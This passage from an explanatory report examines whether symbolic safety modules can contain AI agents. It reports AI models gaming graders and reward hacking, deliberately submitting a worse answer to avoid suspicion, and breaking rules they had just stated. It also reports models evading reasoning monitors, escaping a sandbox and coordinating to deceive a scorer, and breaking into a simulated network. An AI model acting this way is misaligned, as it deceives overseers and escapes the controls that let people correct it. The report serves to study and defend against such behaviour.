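| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

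The exact order of the models is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance, and models from the same company also differ widely. Frequent cheating is therefore not inevitable in language models. Developers' training choices probably explain much of the spread, although the models also differ in size and ability, and the tracker doesn't separate these causes.

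Some models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model.

Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that ran 1,000 similar tasks a day would expect about eight cases of cheating. In the storage scenario, a symbolic guardrail could have prevented the deletion on every run by checking whether another team was using the file, but only if somebody had thought to write that rule.

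Telling models not to cheat helps less than enforcing the rule would. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four showed signs that a prompt had made them cheat more. Models also searched the web for answers less often and probed the computers that ran the test more often, which resembles moving to the nearest unblocked strategy.

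Some models broke rules they had just mentioned. In a study published in July, AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or if the rules explicitly prohibited it. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat. According to The Decoder, every model in the study tried to, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway. A supervisor reading the model's reasoning would have seen that it knew the rule, as with the agent that noted a step was done and then repeated it.

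### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards a model when a grader scores its work highly, which may give the model a reason to cheat. The grader is usually an automated program and can only reward what it detects. A model could learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever scores highly, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these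 preferences. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

In one experiment, the model had made a promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
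|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on the grader's apparent preferences. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend in the average of 14 coding tests, where the invented documents described harmless preferences about programming style. When the documents gave conflicting preferences from two authorities other than the grader, the results changed much less during training. This suggests the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just to instructions in general.

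The trend comes from one training run of one model, and it was stronger in some tests than in others. In a second model, gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues count monitors used after deployment as graders, so the finding is relevant to safety modules too. A model that seeks the module's approval might behave perfectly while the module is checking it, leaving its owners unable to tell what it would do unchecked.

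There is also evidence that models adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI acknowledged in its launch material for GPT-6 Astra that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

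### The computer under the module

Unlike a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, a gate made of ordinary code can't be persuaded. But anyone who takes over the computer it runs on can change the gate or the records it checks.

AISI's hardest test of this kind of ability is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers worked out the likely threats, reviewed the network's security and did not plant a way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

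AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because the models' safeguards against hacking were off, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

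Other tests show the ability has limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved only 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, though that was far more than the 34 GPT-5.6 Sol solved.

For the airline, the Zero Energy result means putting the gate on a separate computer may not be enough if an ordinary company network connects that computer to the agent. Verified software would leave fewer ways in, but it wouldn't protect against a stolen administrator's password. Breaking into the network was the models' task, so the result doesn't show that an agent would attack unprompted.

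### Has a model defeated a symbolic module?

These results are strong evidence that some models can break into networks, at least when nobody is actively defending them. They also show that a low rate of cheating is little evidence of what a model could do if it tried. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests but was one of the two models that broke into AISI's network.

A model's inclination to cheat also depends on what it has just seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with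 a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A company that runs many agents would therefore be unwise to assume that refusing one agent will make the others comply. A gate that refuses every repeated attempt would still work, but agents that can see each other's failed attempts might learn which variations are left to try.

No model in these incidents and tests bypassed or rewrote a symbolic safety module. The nearest case involved OpenAI's models in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that they had broken out of an isolated test environment, unlike the models in cases where somebody had left the connection open. Faisal reports that they then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages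 while looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

The barrier in that case was a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach but doesn't check each action against a written policy. A sandbox is still code that enforces limits, and builders might rely on one to keep an agent away from its gate. The escape is therefore evidence about the last two assumptions behind a module's guarantee, that the module checks every relevant action and that it stays intact. It isn't evidence that a model can get a forbidden call past a correct rule.

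The lack of a recorded bypass is only mildly reassuring. The guardrail studies by Hong and colleagues and by Sankar and colleagues used less capable models and didn't ask them to attack the guardrail's own code. A more direct test would put a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra behind a gate like the airline's, give it a goal that the gate blocks, and record whether the model reaches the gate's code, its records or the person who maintains it.
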